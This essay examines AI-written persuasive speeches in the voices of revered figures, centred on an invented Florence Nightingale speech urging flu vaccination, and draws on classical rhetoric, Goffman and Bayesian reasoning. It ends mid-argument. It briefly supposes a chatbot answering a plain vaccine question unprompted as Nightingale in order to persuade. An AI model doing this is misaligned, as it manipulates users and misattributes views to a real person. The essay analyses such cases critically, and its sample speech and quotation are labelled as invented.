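# Putting Words in the Mouths of Revered Figures: Personification, Borrowed Authority and the Limits of Benevolent Persuasion

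## What it means to write a speech for a real person

A speech for a real person is a first-person text that someone else writes and presents in that person's voice. Rhetoricians call this very old device personification, or prosopopoeia. Teachers have used it to enliven history, preachers to have a saint plead with a congregation, and campaigners to enlist famous people who have died. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write such speeches in seconds for anyone who asks.

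Many speeches written for real people are harmless exercises. The hard cases are speeches meant to persuade an audience to believe or do something, written in the voice of a revered figure. A revered figure here is a real person, living or dead, whose name alone makes many people readier to believe or obey. Such a speech has borrowed authority, because part of its force comes from the name and not from the reasons it gives. Few people defend this when the aim is profit, as in a fake celebrity endorsement of an investment scheme. People disagree when the aim is to benefit the audience or somebody else. May an AI system write persuasive words in a revered figure's name when the purpose is good?

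A defender will argue that if a familiar voice persuades a few thousand more people to get vaccinated, some of them will avoid a serious illness, and it is hard to name anyone who is worse off. A critic will answer that the speaker never said the words, might not have agreed with them, and never gave anyone permission to use her name. How much each argument matters depends on the details of the case, so it helps to take one case and vary them.

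### Four versions of one speech

Florence Nightingale (1820–1910) led a party of British nurses in the Crimean War and spent the following decades reforming nursing, hospital design and army health. Her name is still highly respected. When the UK set up temporary hospitals for COVID-19 patients in 2020, the health service called them Nightingale Hospitals. In *Celebrating Florence Nightingale's bicentenary*, Natasha McEnroe (2020) wrote, "No other name could have been as suitable."

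Suppose that a health charity wants more people, hospital staff above all, to have a flu vaccination. It asks an AI system for a first-person speech by Nightingale. The system returns a text with these lines in it, every one of them made up:

> At Scutari more of our soldiers died of disease than of wounds. We let in the air and scrubbed the wards. I learned that a nurse may carry sickness to the bedside on her hands. If I were on your ward this winter, I would have my influenza vaccination before I touched any patient.

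In the *classroom speech*, a teacher reads the text to pupils who know that a computer wrote it last week. In the *labelled campaign*, the charity puts the text on posters and in online advertisements with a label that identifies the words as invented and names who invented them. In the *unlabelled post*, the same text appears on social media under Nightingale's portrait without the label, and people share it as something she wrote. The charity may not have intended this, since a stranger could have cropped the poster. In the *invented quotation*, the charity drops the speech and prints one made-up sentence in a leaflet, in quotation marks above her name: "The nurse who refuses vaccination brings the enemy into the ward." The post and the leaflet are both false attributions, meaning that they present words as coming from a person who did not say or write them.

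Current AI systems can easily write such a speech and generate a voice and an animated face to deliver it. Nir Eisikovits and Daniel Feldman, in Religion Unplugged's *Making AI Dead Facsimiles Raises Ethical Quandaries* (2025), describe several cases from a few weeks of that spring. At the sentencing of the man who shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage incident, an AI-generated Pelkey delivered a victim impact statement written by his family. The judge said he was deeply moved and gave the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The BBC used an AI-generated Agatha Christie to teach a writing course. Israeli officials planned an independence concert in which AI versions of four dead singers would perform with a living one, Yardena Arazi, but she pulled out and the concert did not take place.

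### What Nightingale put on record

Nightingale could have said the opening of the sample speech. McEnroe reports that far more men in the Crimean War died of disease, infection and exposure than in battle, and that Nightingale made this fact public to great effect. She could also have said the lines about air and scrubbing, since ventilation and strict hygiene were the core of the nursing she promoted. She described the improvements at Scutari, the British base hospital near Constantinople, as the joint work of nurses, doctors and a Sanitary Commission sent from London, so "we" is the right pronoun.

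If the system had changed the wording slightly, to "I counted the dead at Scutari", it would have made a disputed claim. McEnroe writes that Nightingale began to collect data there on the number and causes of deaths. Lynn McDonald, who edited Nightingale's collected works, flatly denies this in *The real goods and the oversell* (2020). She argues that Nightingale had neither the mandate nor the staff, and that the published death rates begin in April 1854, whereas Nightingale arrived only in November. Nightingale's analysis came after the war and drew on official War Office statistics. The dates show that she cannot have gathered the whole published series, though they don't rule out some counting of her own. McDonald also complains more broadly that admirers, including eminent statisticians, have embellished the story "while making a muddle of her legacy". Those admirers were trying to report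 what she did, and a writer who is trying to move an audience has less reason to be careful.

The line about the nurse's hands is harder. Nightingale grew up with the miasma theory, which held that foul air causes disease. In *Notes on Hospitals*, first published in 1859, she ridiculed the doctrine of contagion, by which she meant the passing of disease from person to person by contact. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* quotes the passage, in which she saw no proof that contagion existed and held that "Infection acts through the air." Disease on a nurse's hands spreads by contact, so the Nightingale who wrote that book would have struck the line out.

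By 1882 Nightingale was giving different advice. Hospitals should "always have chlorinated soda for nurses to wash their hands", particularly after handling a suspicious case. She added that if it took the skin off, it must be bad for the germs. The Florence Nightingale Museum's *Statistician & Evidence Based Healthcare* quotes this to show that she came to accept germ theory. McEnroe agrees that she did, slowly and late in life.

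Her biographer Lytton Strachey instead described her laughing at the "germ-fetish" years after the discoveries of Pasteur and Lister, and denying that infection existed because she had never seen it, in a passage Thomas McKeown quotes in *Florence Nightingale* in the London Review of Books. The denial conflicts with *Notes on Hospitals*, where she affirms infection and rejects contagion. She may have laughed at germs in some earlier period. Her own dated words deserve more weight than a satirist's paraphrase, but her advice about hand-washing falls well short of stating germ theory, and she could have given it on practical grounds alone. A speechwriter therefore has to decide whether the Nightingale of 1859 or of 1882 is speaking.

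Neither McEnroe nor McDonald says what Nightingale thought of vaccination. McEnroe mentions it only to explain that hygiene, quarantine and basic care were among the main ways of fighting disease before vaccination became widespread, and McDonald's survey of what Nightingale did and did not do never mentions it. She may well have given an opinion on smallpox vaccination somewhere in her large surviving correspondence, because it was a political controversy in her lifetime. The law required it for infants, and opponents had organised against the law in towns such as Gloucester. Her other opinions are a poor guide to what she would have thought. She trusted ventilation and doubted contagion, so she might have sided with the opponents who held that clean water and fresh air made vaccination unnecessary, but she might also have sided with the doctors. She could not have had a view on influenza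 vaccination, because scientists first isolated the human influenza virus in 1933, twenty-three years after her death.

The charity could reply that Nightingale followed the evidence on what kills patients, and that since the evidence now favours vaccination, she would favour it too. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but it describes an imaginary Nightingale with a modern medical education, and the charity supplied the premises. Eisikovits and Feldman raise the same difficulty about a simulated Martin Luther King Jr. urging unity on a divided country, since nobody knows what he would have thought of present divisions. An extrapolation can support a sentence such as "vaccination is in keeping with her methods", which a reader can examine and dispute. But "I should have my influenza vaccination" leaves out the inference and states only its conclusion, in the same confident voice as the true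 sentence about Scutari.

### Where the versions differ

The cases differ most obviously in what the audience believes about who wrote the speech. The pupils know that Nightingale did not write it, as do members of the public who read the notice in the labelled campaign. People who share the unlabelled post think she did, and so do readers of the leaflet, where the quotation marks are a specific assurance that these were her exact words.

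Yet the text is the same in the classroom, on the poster and in the post. An AI system asked for a Nightingale speech on flu vaccination cannot tell from the request alone which use it is helping with, because that depends on what people do with the speech afterwards. Any rule a developer writes for such requests has to allow for that uncertainty. A request for an invented quotation is easier to spot, since someone has to ask for a sentence to print above her name.

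How far the words go beyond the record is a separate matter. If the charity had printed "Nurses should wash their hands after every doubtful case" as a quotation, the attribution would have been false, but the words would have given a fair idea of her advice in 1882. An honestly labelled speech can still badly misrepresent her views. An audience can make two mistakes, one about who wrote the words and one about what Nightingale thought, and a label guards only against the first. Someone who reads the notice on the poster may understand that the charity wrote the speech and still come away thinking that Nightingale favoured vaccination.

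It also matters whether the person is alive. Unlike Nightingale, a living nurse or scientist could consent, protest or issue a correction, and has a career and relationships that an invented speech might damage. Audiences would also take the words as the person's current opinion of influenza vaccines, which did not exist in Nightingale's lifetime.

In all four versions the charity also chose the cause, without any involvement from Nightingale. She did lend her voice to a charity at least once. On 30 July 1890 a representative of Thomas Edison's company recorded her at her home in South Street. According to the Florence Nightingale Museum's *Florence the Woman*, the recording contains the only words of hers that can be heard. The Wellcome Collection, which holds a copy, says it was made to raise money for impoverished veterans of the Charge of the Light Brigade. She spoke of a time when she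 would be just a name, and said "I hope my voice may perpetuate the great work of my life".

That hope was about Nightingale's own voice and her own work, and she spoke it for old soldiers whom she called her comrades. It hardly gives a charity permission to use her voice for every cause it regards as a continuation of that work. The goal may not even come from a charity. If a member of the public asked a chatbot a plain question about flu vaccines and it replied unprompted as Florence Nightingale, the choice to persuade, and to do it in her name, would lie with the system or the company that trained it.

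### Neighbouring practices

The practice closest to writing a speech for a real person is quoting one. Nightingale wrote in *Notes on Hospitals* that the very first requirement in a hospital is "that it should do the sick no harm", and the charity can honestly print those words over her name. Eisikovits and Feldman draw the line between a politician who quotes Churchill, or even tries to sound like him, and one who has "him" speak alongside.

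Real quotations can also mislead. If the sentence about harm appeared above a paragraph on flu vaccination, readers would think she was discussing vaccines, but she was concerned about hospitals that made patients sicker. An opponent of vaccination could just as accurately quote her disbelief in contagion and leave out the 1882 advice. Both quotations would misrepresent her opinion in her own words, whereas the made-up line about washing hands expresses an opinion she held in words she didn't write.

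A ghostwriter composes the words, but the named person reads them, approves them and answers for them. A minister who delivers a speechwriter's draft makes its claims her own. Nightingale's published work partly resembles this. McDonald thinks that she probably did not do the mathematics or prepare the charts for her famous reports herself; she relied on the statistician William Farr and his office, and in an 1859 paper she stated which tables they had prepared. The result was still hers because she chose the questions and took responsibility for the answers, which a dead person cannot do. Heirs or an estate may allow the use of a name, but they cannot adopt an opinion on the dead person's behalf.

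Parody and historical fiction both depend on an audience that recognises invention. The parodist exaggerates so that nobody mistakes the joke for the person, and a novelist who gives Nightingale a conversation at Scutari relies on readers to know what a novel is. The classroom speech also depends on this recognition. The setting tells the audience that the words are invented, but only while the words stay in it. If someone copies a paragraph from the novel and posts it under her portrait without a label, readers can no longer tell that it is fiction. Fiction can also persuade, so calling a book a novel does not settle whether it portrays someone fairly.

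A pen name hides an author's identity without using another real person's. When Mary Ann Evans published as George Eliot, readers were wrong about who had written the books, but there was no real George Eliot whose reputation she could draw on or whose views she could misstate. If she had signed them "Charles Dickens", it would have been forgery.

The charity can also invoke Nightingale in its own voice, without inventing any words for her. McEnroe does this at the end of her essay, suggesting that the most fitting birthday tribute would be for politicians to listen to health professionals on the front line. McDonald does it more boldly, closing with a wish to see Nightingale in charge of climate change. Both writers borrow some authority from Nightingale's name, but each opinion is plainly the writer's own, so a reader who doubts that Nightingale would have agreed knows to argue with the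 writer.

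## Personification in rhetorical theory

Greek and Roman teachers trained boys to write speeches in the voices of other people, and orators used the skill in court. The teachers wrote a good deal about how to do this well but very little about when it was honest, mainly because audiences could hardly fail to notice that the speaker had invented the words.

### What an orator may do

Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome in the first century AD, describes prosopopoeia in his *Institutio Oratoria* (translated by H. E. Butler, 1920) as a bold figure that lends a speech variety and life. An orator can use it to display his opponents' private thoughts, as though they were talking to themselves. He can also invent conversations, or put advice, reproach, complaint, praise or pity into the mouths of suitable people. He may even "bring down the gods from heaven and raise the dead", and give a voice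 to cities and peoples. The charity's speech, in which a dead nurse advises living ones, is an ordinary example.

Quintilian attaches a condition to the first of these uses. The thoughts a speaker invents for an opponent must be ones the opponent "may reasonably be supposed to have had". Otherwise, he says, they will not carry conviction, so his advice is about winning, not fairness. Elsewhere he extends the demand to every borrowed voice, requiring each to have its own character.

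Quintilian also advises orators to soften the figure when they give a voice to something that has none. The Roman advocate Cicero did this when he imagined what would follow "if my country", along with all Italy, were to address him. In a bolder passage he had the country plead with the conspirator Catiline directly, though even there he added that she never uttered a word. Quintilian notes that older orators introduced an imagined scene with a phrase such as "Imagine that you see". These phrases were meant to make the device easier to accept, but they also make it plain that the orator is inventing. The charity's text has a conditional too, "If I were on your ward this winter", but Nightingale speaks it, and it gives no hint that somebody else is imagining her.

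An orator could also invent documents. In an inheritance case, the prosecution had read out a will that warmly praised one Gallio and named him as heir. Asinius, for the defence, replied with a mock will in the same style, in which the writer expresses great affection for his mother but leaves her nothing. Quintilian thought this bordered on parody. The mock will worked because the court had just heard the original, but it would have been a forgery if someone had slipped it among a dead man's papers.

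### The school exercise

Boys learned personification through a graded course of preliminary exercises, the progymnasmata. Four Greek handbooks for the course survive, and Kennedy translated them in *Progymnasmata* (2003). Pupils began the exercises once they could read and write, to prepare for full practice speeches. They wrote their compositions and often read them aloud to the teacher or the class.

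Aphthonius, whose fourth-century handbook became the most influential, distinguishes three forms. In ethopoeia the speaker is a known person and the writer invents only the characterisation, as when a pupil composes what Heracles would say when King Eurystheus gives him his orders. In eidolopoeia the speaker is a known person who is dead. Aphthonius keeps the word prosopopoeia for cases where the writer invents the speaker as well, as the playwright Menander did when he brought Disproof on stage as a character.

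Kennedy explains that this classification depends on whether the speaker is alive or dead when the speech takes place. Words that Heracles might have spoken in life are ethopoeia, and words he might have spoken after death are eidolopoeia. Ancient critics could disagree about how to classify a particular work. When the orator Aristides had four dead Athenian statesmen return and answer an attack by Plato, a critic named Sopatros classed the result as ethopoeia because the men appeared as living.

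The distinction shows how much a writer has had to add. If the charity had set its speech in 1882, with Nightingale telling nurses to keep chlorinated soda on the ward, the speech would be ethopoeia, and a historian could check it against what she wrote that year. Because she instead addresses a ward "this winter", the speech is eidolopoeia, and the charity has to decide what she would think of a vaccine she never knew.

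Not everyone used the terms this way. Theon, who wrote another of the handbooks, called any speech in character prosopopoeia, and Kennedy thinks he did not know of the threefold division. Most scholars date Theon to the first century, which would explain this. But Heath, in *Theon and the History of the Progymnasmata*, argues that he probably wrote in the fifth century, in which case he is more likely to have known the division and ignored it. Quintilian did know that some authorities used the word only where both the person and the words were fictitious. He preferred a single term, arguing that nobody can imagine a speech without imagining a person to speak it.

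Theon gives the most practical instructions. Before writing, the pupil should consider the speaker's personality, age and social status, the person addressed, the place, the occasion and the subject. A soldier talks differently from a farmer, and a Spartan uses fewer words than an Athenian. If the speech urges somebody to act, it should present the action as possible, easy, noble, beneficial and something others have done before. It should also mention any earlier relationship between the speaker and the person addressed. Nightingale's standing among nurses would help the charity here.

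Aphthonius gives a complete example, "What words Niobe might say when her children lie dead". In the myth, Niobe boasts that she is at least the equal of the goddess Leto, who has only two children, and those two kill all of Niobe's. Her speech follows the handbook's order, from present to past to future. She laments that she is childless, recalls her quarrel with Leto and her father's banishment by the gods, and asks where she can turn. Finally she wishes to become something that feels nothing, but fears she may go on weeping even then. The ending depends on something every pupil knew, that Zeus would turn her into a weeping stone.

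The title of such an exercise made it clear that the speech was invented. Anyone who heard the question "What words would Cyrus say when marching against the Massagetae?" knew that a pupil was about to offer an answer. Some history teachers still set work of this kind. The charity could head its poster "What would Florence Nightingale say to a nurse who has not had a flu vaccination?" so that readers would at least know they were reading someone's guess.

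### Cicero raises Appius Claudius

In 56 BC Cicero defended Marcus Caelius Rufus, a young man he had helped to train. He reduced the case to two accusations: that Caelius had obtained gold from Clodia, an aristocratic widow, and that he had then tried to poison her. Much of the defence attacked her character. In *Pro Caelio* (translated by R. Y. Hathorn, 1951), Cicero concedes that it would be ungentlemanly to drag in a lady's name if the prosecution did not depend on her. Cicero also had a quarrel with her brother, so the jury had reason to suspect him of acting on a private grudge.

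Cicero asks Clodia whether she would like him to deal with her severely or in a more modern style. To be severe, he says, he will have to call up someone from the dead, and he chooses her ancestor Appius Claudius Caecus, "the Blind". Cicero remarks that Appius will suffer least because he will not have to look at her. Feminae Romanae's *Notes to Cicero, Pro Caelio 33-34* dates Appius's second consulship to 296 BC, 240 years before the trial.

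Appius begins by asking Clodia what business she had with Caelius. He lists the consuls in her family and compares her with two of its virtuous women. He then asks whether he opposed a peace with King Pyrrhus to help her strike shameful bargains with her lovers. He had also given Rome its first aqueduct and the Appian Way, and he accuses her of dirtying the water and taking married men for drives along the road.

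Cicero says openly that Appius will "speak for me", so that Clodia does not get angry with Cicero himself. An advocate who abused a noble widow in these terms might have looked like a bully, but a distant ancestor has some right to scold her. Appius's age and public record also add weight to the rebuke. Cicero used this effect again when he made the elder Cato the speaker of his essay *On Old Age*.

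No juror can have thought that Appius was speaking, because Cicero announces him and makes the speech conditional: "Doubtless if he rose among us he would say something about like this". A second translation, Performing Cicero's *In Defense of Marcus Caelius*, keeps the condition with "If he stood here". Afterward, Cicero worries aloud that the stern old man may turn on Caelius, and tells Clodia that he is no longer speaking "through the mouth of another". He then dismisses Appius as an unfeeling rustic and impersonates Clodia's younger brother, who was alive. The brother advises her to forget Caelius and choose another of the young men who swim near her gardens on the Tiber. Quintilian cites both speeches as examples of fictitious speeches by historical persons, with Appius rebuking Clodia for immorality and her brother encouraging her in it. Kennedy considers the Appius passage probably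 the best example of eidolopoeia in ancient oratory.

The jurors could still have come away with a false belief about Clodia. Appius asks whether Caelius was a relative or a friend of her husband, answers that he was not, and concludes that only "hot and headstrong passion" can explain the friendship. This is a poor argument, since people lend money for many reasons. It might have drawn an objection had Cicero not put it in the mouth of an indignant ancestor, where it passes as part of the act. Similarly, readers who enjoy the charity's performance of Nightingale may not ask how she reached her conclusion about influenza vaccination.

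### What readers of Thucydides know

The historian Thucydides presents a harder case. His *History of the Peloponnesian War*, about the war between Athens and Sparta in the late fifth century BC, contains many speeches by generals and politicians. He explains early on that he had heard some himself and had reports of others, but nobody could remember them word for word. He therefore decided to "make the speakers say what was in my opinion demanded of them" by each occasion (in the 1914 edition of Richard Crawley's translation), while keeping as close as possible to the general sense of what they really said. He held his account of events to a stricter standard, and tested eyewitness reports as rigorously as he could.

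The two halves of that promise are in tension, because what an occasion demanded is a matter of Thucydides's judgement, while the general sense of a speech is a matter of fact. Scholars also disagree about the translation. Lehmann (2015), in *Thucydides 1.22*, presents three versions together. In Rex Warner's, the speakers say what each situation "called for", much as in Crawley's. In Eckart Schütrumpf's, they say what they "most likely might have said". Schütrumpf defends this reading in *As I thought that the speakers most likely might have spoken* (2011), comparing the method to how orators of the time argued from probability. If he is right, Thucydides treated the fact that a speech suited the occasion as evidence that the speaker had said something like it.

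In *The speeches in Thucydides and the Mytilene debate* (1975), Donald Kagan identified the main question as whether Thucydides tried to reproduce the speakers' arguments accurately or felt free to invent arguments and even whole speeches. He found little agreement after a very long debate. The best-known speech is Pericles' oration over the Athenian war dead in the winter of 431–430 BC. *The Historical Context of Thucydides' Funeral Oration* (2000) opens with one scholar's despairing description of it as "unquantifiably authentic", meaning that it corresponds to some degree to what Pericles said, but nobody knows how closely.

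A careful reader of the funeral speech knows that Thucydides chose the wording, but cannot tell which of the arguments were Pericles's, because Thucydides explained his method openly but only in general terms. The jurors in 56 BC did not have this problem, since they knew that Appius had contributed nothing. Thucydides's explanation is also in his first book, while the speech is in his second, so anyone who reads the speech as an extract may never see the explanation.

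A poster with the words "Based on the writings of Florence Nightingale" would leave its readers in a similar position to those of Thucydides. The notice would be accurate but incomplete, because readers could not tell that the sentence about deaths at Scutari comes from the record and the one about influenza vaccination comes from the charity. Thucydides could perhaps not have done much better, given his failing memory and mixed informants. The charity has Nightingale's published books and could mark which lines are based on them.

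### Fitness and known performance

These examples suggest two conditions for an honest speech in another person's voice. The words should fit the person and the occasion, and the audience should know that somebody else is performing. Quintilian and Theon insist on the first condition. They had less need to insist on the second, because the audience in a classroom or a court could see the performer.

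Fitness has two parts, manner and opinion, and a speech can fit its speaker in one but not the other. Theon is mostly concerned with manner, such as the Spartan's few words. Quintilian's remark about an opponent's thoughts concerns opinion, or what the person would have believed. A good mimic could make Nightingale denounce vaccination in perfect Victorian prose, or recommend chlorinated soda in modern slang. Language models are strong mimics and can produce her manner on subjects where no record of her opinion exists.

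Both kinds of fitness improve a performance when the audience knows it is one. Pupils who hear the classroom speech get a better sense of how Nightingale wrote and thought, and can argue about whether the last line suits her.

Without that knowledge, readers take a fitting manner as evidence that the words are genuine. Most people would laugh at the unlabelled post if it were full of slang, but they share it because it sounds like a Victorian nurse and starts with a correct fact about Scutari. Improving the imitation makes readers more likely to believe, wrongly, that she wrote the post, and they learn nothing about her views on influenza.

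A defender of well-meant invention could fairly reply that the harm is limited when a made-up quotation matches the person's real opinions, as the one about washing hands matches Nightingale's. But readers of that quotation also believe she said something she did not say, and the better it matches her opinions, the longer it will take anyone to notice. The defence does not apply to the line on influenza vaccination, because she had no opinion on the subject.

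Ghostwriting looks like a counterexample, because the writer fits the speech to the client in order to hide himself, and Quintilian sees nothing wrong with this. He greatly admired Lysias, an Athenian who wrote court speeches for uneducated clients to deliver as their own. Cicero also wrote for others, and Quintilian says that Cicero's clients "spoke better than they could by nature" while still seeming to speak in their own persons. A client who delivered such a speech had made the words his own, as a minister does with a speechwriter's draft, so a jury that wrongly thought he had composed it was still right about whose case it was.

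### Who stands behind the words

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) argues that the everyday word "speaker" conflates three roles. The animator, "the sounding box in use", produces the sound. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to their content. Usually one person fills all three roles, but someone who reads out another person's deposition is only its animator. Goffman also describes a figure, a character within the talk who may be absent or mythical. Goodwin and Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, list the figure as a fourth category.

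Suppose the charity turns its speech into a video. It asks a model to write the text and has a digital replica of Nightingale deliver it.

| Speech | Animator | Author | Principal | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client delivers a speech by Lysias | The client | Lysias | The client | The client, as "I" |
| Cicero speaks as Appius | Cicero | Cicero | Cicero, on behalf of Caelius | Appius |
| The charity's video | The replica | The model, on the charity's instructions | The charity | Nightingale |
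| The same video, as a deceived viewer understands it | A replica or an actress | Nightingale | Nightingale | Nightingale, as "I" |

A viewer can be deceived without believing that the footage is old, if they believe that the replica is reading out something Nightingale wrote. They then take the figure for the principal and think that Nightingale herself is committed to influenza vaccination. Juries who listened to Lysias's clients could be wrong about the speech's author, but they knew that the client was the principal.

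The replica also removes a safeguard that Cicero's jury had. The jurors heard Appius's words in Cicero's voice and saw Cicero's face, which constantly reminded them that Appius was not there. A replica matches the figure's voice and appearance, so the audience will know it is a performance only if the charity tells them. The risk is greater with sound alone, because a real recording of Nightingale exists and a listener could mistake the clip for another real recording.

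The charity and the model share authorship of the video. The charity chose the main sentiment, that hospital staff should have the vaccination. The model supplied the wording and added some claims nobody had asked for, such as the line in which Nightingale learns that a nurse can carry sickness on her hands. By publishing the video, the charity also commits itself to that claim about Nightingale, whether or not anyone there has checked it.

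For this reason, a label that reads only "AI-generated" is not enough. It identifies a machine as the author but leaves out the principal, the charity that requested the speech. A viewer might suppose that a neutral system had studied Nightingale's papers and worked out what she would think, when in fact the charity asked for a speech in which she recommended vaccination. The label in the labelled campaign names the charity, so viewers know whose position it is and can judge it accordingly.

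Goffman points out that speakers often leave out such markers without confusing anyone. If someone asks what a colleague said, the answer can be simply "Shut the window", because the question lets the listener supply the missing "he said". Readers similarly rely on a poster's label to interpret the speech beneath it. Once a stranger crops the label away, they can only take the "I" in the text to be Nightingale.

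## How a respected name changes what an audience believes

Cicero wrote *On Old Age* at sixty-two to reconcile himself and his friend Atticus to their advancing years. James Reid's edition of *Cato Maior de Senectute* (1882) dates it to April 44 BC. Nearly all of it is a speech by Cato the Elder, a statesman who had died a century before. Cicero says in the preface that he picked Cato "to give my essay greater weight". An earlier Greek writer, Aristo, had given his discourse to Tithonus, who in myth grows old for ever without dying, but Cicero thought that "a mere fable would have lacked conviction". He concedes that his Cato shows more learning than the real one did in his own books, and suggests crediting the Greek literature Cato studied late in life. He also tells Atticus that the views are his own, since "Cato's own words will at once explain all I feel about old age."

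This is openly borrowed authority. Salvian, a fifth-century priest who published a tract as "Timothy", reasoned similarly but did not tell his readers. Cicero repeated the idea in his book on friendship, *De Amicitia*, where the main speaker is Gaius Laelius, a statesman famous for his friendship with the younger Scipio Africanus. In the translation titled *On Friendship*, Cicero writes that a discussion of this sort "gains somehow in weight from the authority of men ...". He felt the effect himself, saying in W. A. Falconer's 1923 translation that when he rereads *On Old Age* he is sometimes so moved that "I imagine Cato is the speaker and not myself". He also asks Atticus to forget him for a while and believe that Laelius is talking.

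The book on friendship is less candid in one respect. Cicero says that Laelius really held such a conversation in 129 BC, that someone who was present later repeated it to him, and that he memorised the main points and set them out in his own way. Readers cannot tell how much of the book, if any, goes back to Laelius, and they have the same difficulty with Pericles' speeches in Thucydides.

Cicero's words also suit one of his two speakers better than the other. Andrew Peabody, who translated both books in the nineteenth century, argues in *Cicero on Friendship* that Laelius might have said everything Cicero has him say. But in *Cicero on Old Age* Peabody calls the kindly, spiritual Cato "a mythical creation", completely unlike the harsh old man of history.

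Even if Atticus knew that the opinions were Cicero's, Cato's name could make some of them more believable, partly because of how Cato had lived. He was eighty-three at the time of the imagined conversation and still vigorous, so his life is evidence that an old man can stay active, whoever wrote the speech. His name gives no such support to the book's arguments for the immortality of the soul, some of which Cicero took from Plato, or to the hope of meeting a dead child again, in which Reid sees Cicero's longing for his own daughter.

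### When a name is a reason to believe

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle writes that "We believe good men more fully and more readily than others", especially where certainty is impossible and opinions differ. He adds that a speaker should earn this trust by what he says, not by what people thought of him beforehand. But when a writer puts a speech in Nightingale's mouth, readers trust her before they reach the first sentence. If the speech then shows her to be sensible and humane, the writer has also invented that evidence of her character.

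Aristotle treats the opinions of the respected dead as a kind of witness testimony. His "ancient" witnesses are poets and other notable people whose judgements everybody knows. The Athenians, for instance, cited Homer in a dispute about the island of Salamis. Aristotle considers witnesses who risk punishment for lying good evidence that something happened. On whether an act was just or useful, he prefers the opinion of detached people and trusts ancient witnesses most, "since they cannot be corrupted".

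This argument has some merit, since Nightingale has no job to protect and owns no shares in a vaccine manufacturer. But the advantage disappears if somebody else writes her testimony, because the writer may have the interests she lacks. Aristotle also counts witnesses among the things a speaker finds and uses, rather than the arguments he constructs. The charity invented its quotation but presented it as something it had found.

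John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, gave the appeal to great names its Latin label, *argumentum ad verecundiam*, the argument from reverence. When people gain a reputation through learning, rank or power, others think it immodest to contradict them. Locke objects that this reluctance shows only politeness and has no bearing on whether the respected person is right.

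Locke accepts that people can reasonably believe things they have not proved for themselves. In his example, someone who hears a reputable mathematician state that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles has reasonable grounds to believe it, because the mathematician does not usually assert things beyond his knowledge. Locke also lists what to consider in testimony, including the number of witnesses, their honesty and skill, the purpose of an author and any testimony on the other side. He rejects relying on other people's opinions merely because we think well of those who hold them. On that principle, he writes, men would have reason to be "Papists in Spain, Protestants in England, and Lutherans in Sweden".

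Modern argumentation theorists have turned such considerations into a checklist. They start from a simple pattern, given in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*: if an expert asserts a claim within her field, the claim is plausibly true. The philosopher Douglas Walton attached critical questions to this pattern. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists them: how credible the expert is, whether the claim falls within her field, what she actually said, whether she is honest, whether other experts agree, and what evidence supports her opinion. Walton (2014) concludes in *On a Razor's Edge* that it is better to question expert opinion critically than to accept or reject it on trust alone.

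Nightingale does well on these questions if the subject is the cleanliness of Victorian hospitals. Her 1882 advice about chlorinated soda is a real statement in her own field, though a nurse today would do better to ask an infection specialist. She had no expertise in influenza vaccines. More basically, she never said the sentence in the leaflet, and an argument from expert opinion requires the expert to have made the claim. LibreTexts' *Evaluating Claims to Expertise* advises students to check whether the source "has been quoted accurately", which readers of the leaflet cannot easily do.

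### Expertise and moral standing

People admire Nightingale for her knowledge of hospitals and for her devotion to patients, which are different reasons to listen to her. One of Cicero's characters draws a similar distinction among Romans reputed to be wise. Acilius owed his reputation to skill in civil law, Cato to long experience and shrewdness, and Laelius to his character and learning.

In the last line of the sample speech, Nightingale says she would have her vaccination before touching any patient. The line implies both a medical claim, that a vaccinated nurse is less likely to infect patients, and a moral claim, that the nurse owes them this precaution. Nightingale's devotion to the sick is no evidence for the medical claim, since good people can be wrong about viruses. It might be some evidence for the moral claim, if people should ever defer to others on moral questions.

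Philosophers disagree about whether respected figures can be authorities on moral questions. Aristotle thought they could, since he trusted ancient witnesses on what is just. Locke called morality "the proper science and business of mankind in general", and contrasted it with the practical arts, which belong to specialists. The critical-thinking writer Mark Battersby likewise holds that readers cannot credibly appeal to a source in areas of "moral autonomy", where people should judge for themselves.

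Opponents of moral deference point out that we can judge doctors by whether their patients recover, but we can't assess a person's moral judgements without relying on our own. They also argue that a nurse who has the vaccine only because Nightingale recommended it does not understand what she owes her patients, and will be no better at answering the next moral question. Defenders reply that a nurse who hates needles may not be the best judge of whether she needs the vaccine, and that conscientious people often ask a friend with better judgement, especially when they are tired or have something to gain.

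The defenders seem right about the friend, who knows the circumstances and can explain her reasons. Nightingale died in 1910 and can do neither, so her moral standing should count for less on a question about a modern ward. Even if nurses ought to defer to her moral judgement, that would do little to justify inventing a speech for her, because the speech gives them the charity's judgement instead of hers.

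### The arithmetic of an endorsement

A small calculation shows how much a name can properly add. Suppose an audience is 50% sure of a claim. It thinks that a revered figure would endorse the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the belief the audience should hold after a genuine endorsement:

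(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 80%

Out of 1,000 such claims, 500 would be true. The figure would endorse 400 of the true claims and 100 of the false ones, so 400 of the 500 endorsed claims would be true.

Now suppose that someone invents the endorsement and would have done so whatever the truth. The message appears with probability 1 in either case:

(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 50%

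An audience that knew the endorsement was invented would stay at 50%, but one that mistakes it for genuine moves to 80%, a rise of 30 percentage points that the evidence does not justify.

The third case is an audience that has become suspicious. It learns that half of all messages reporting the figure's opinion, whether for or against a claim, are inventions, and that the inventors always report an endorsement. It cannot tell which messages are genuine. If the claim is true, the chance that a message contains an endorsement is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the claim is false, the chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The audience should therefore believe the claim to this degree:

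(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%

Because people invent endorsements from the figure, every endorsement now raises the audience's belief from 50% to only 60%, including the genuine ones that used to raise it to 80%. A message that she rejected the claim still lowers belief to 20%, because nobody in this example invents her objections.

Inventors wrote half of all the messages but two-thirds of the endorsements, because they never report a rejection. If they had written exactly half of the endorsements, belief would rise to 65%, the average of 80% and 50%. The next table also uses shares of all messages.

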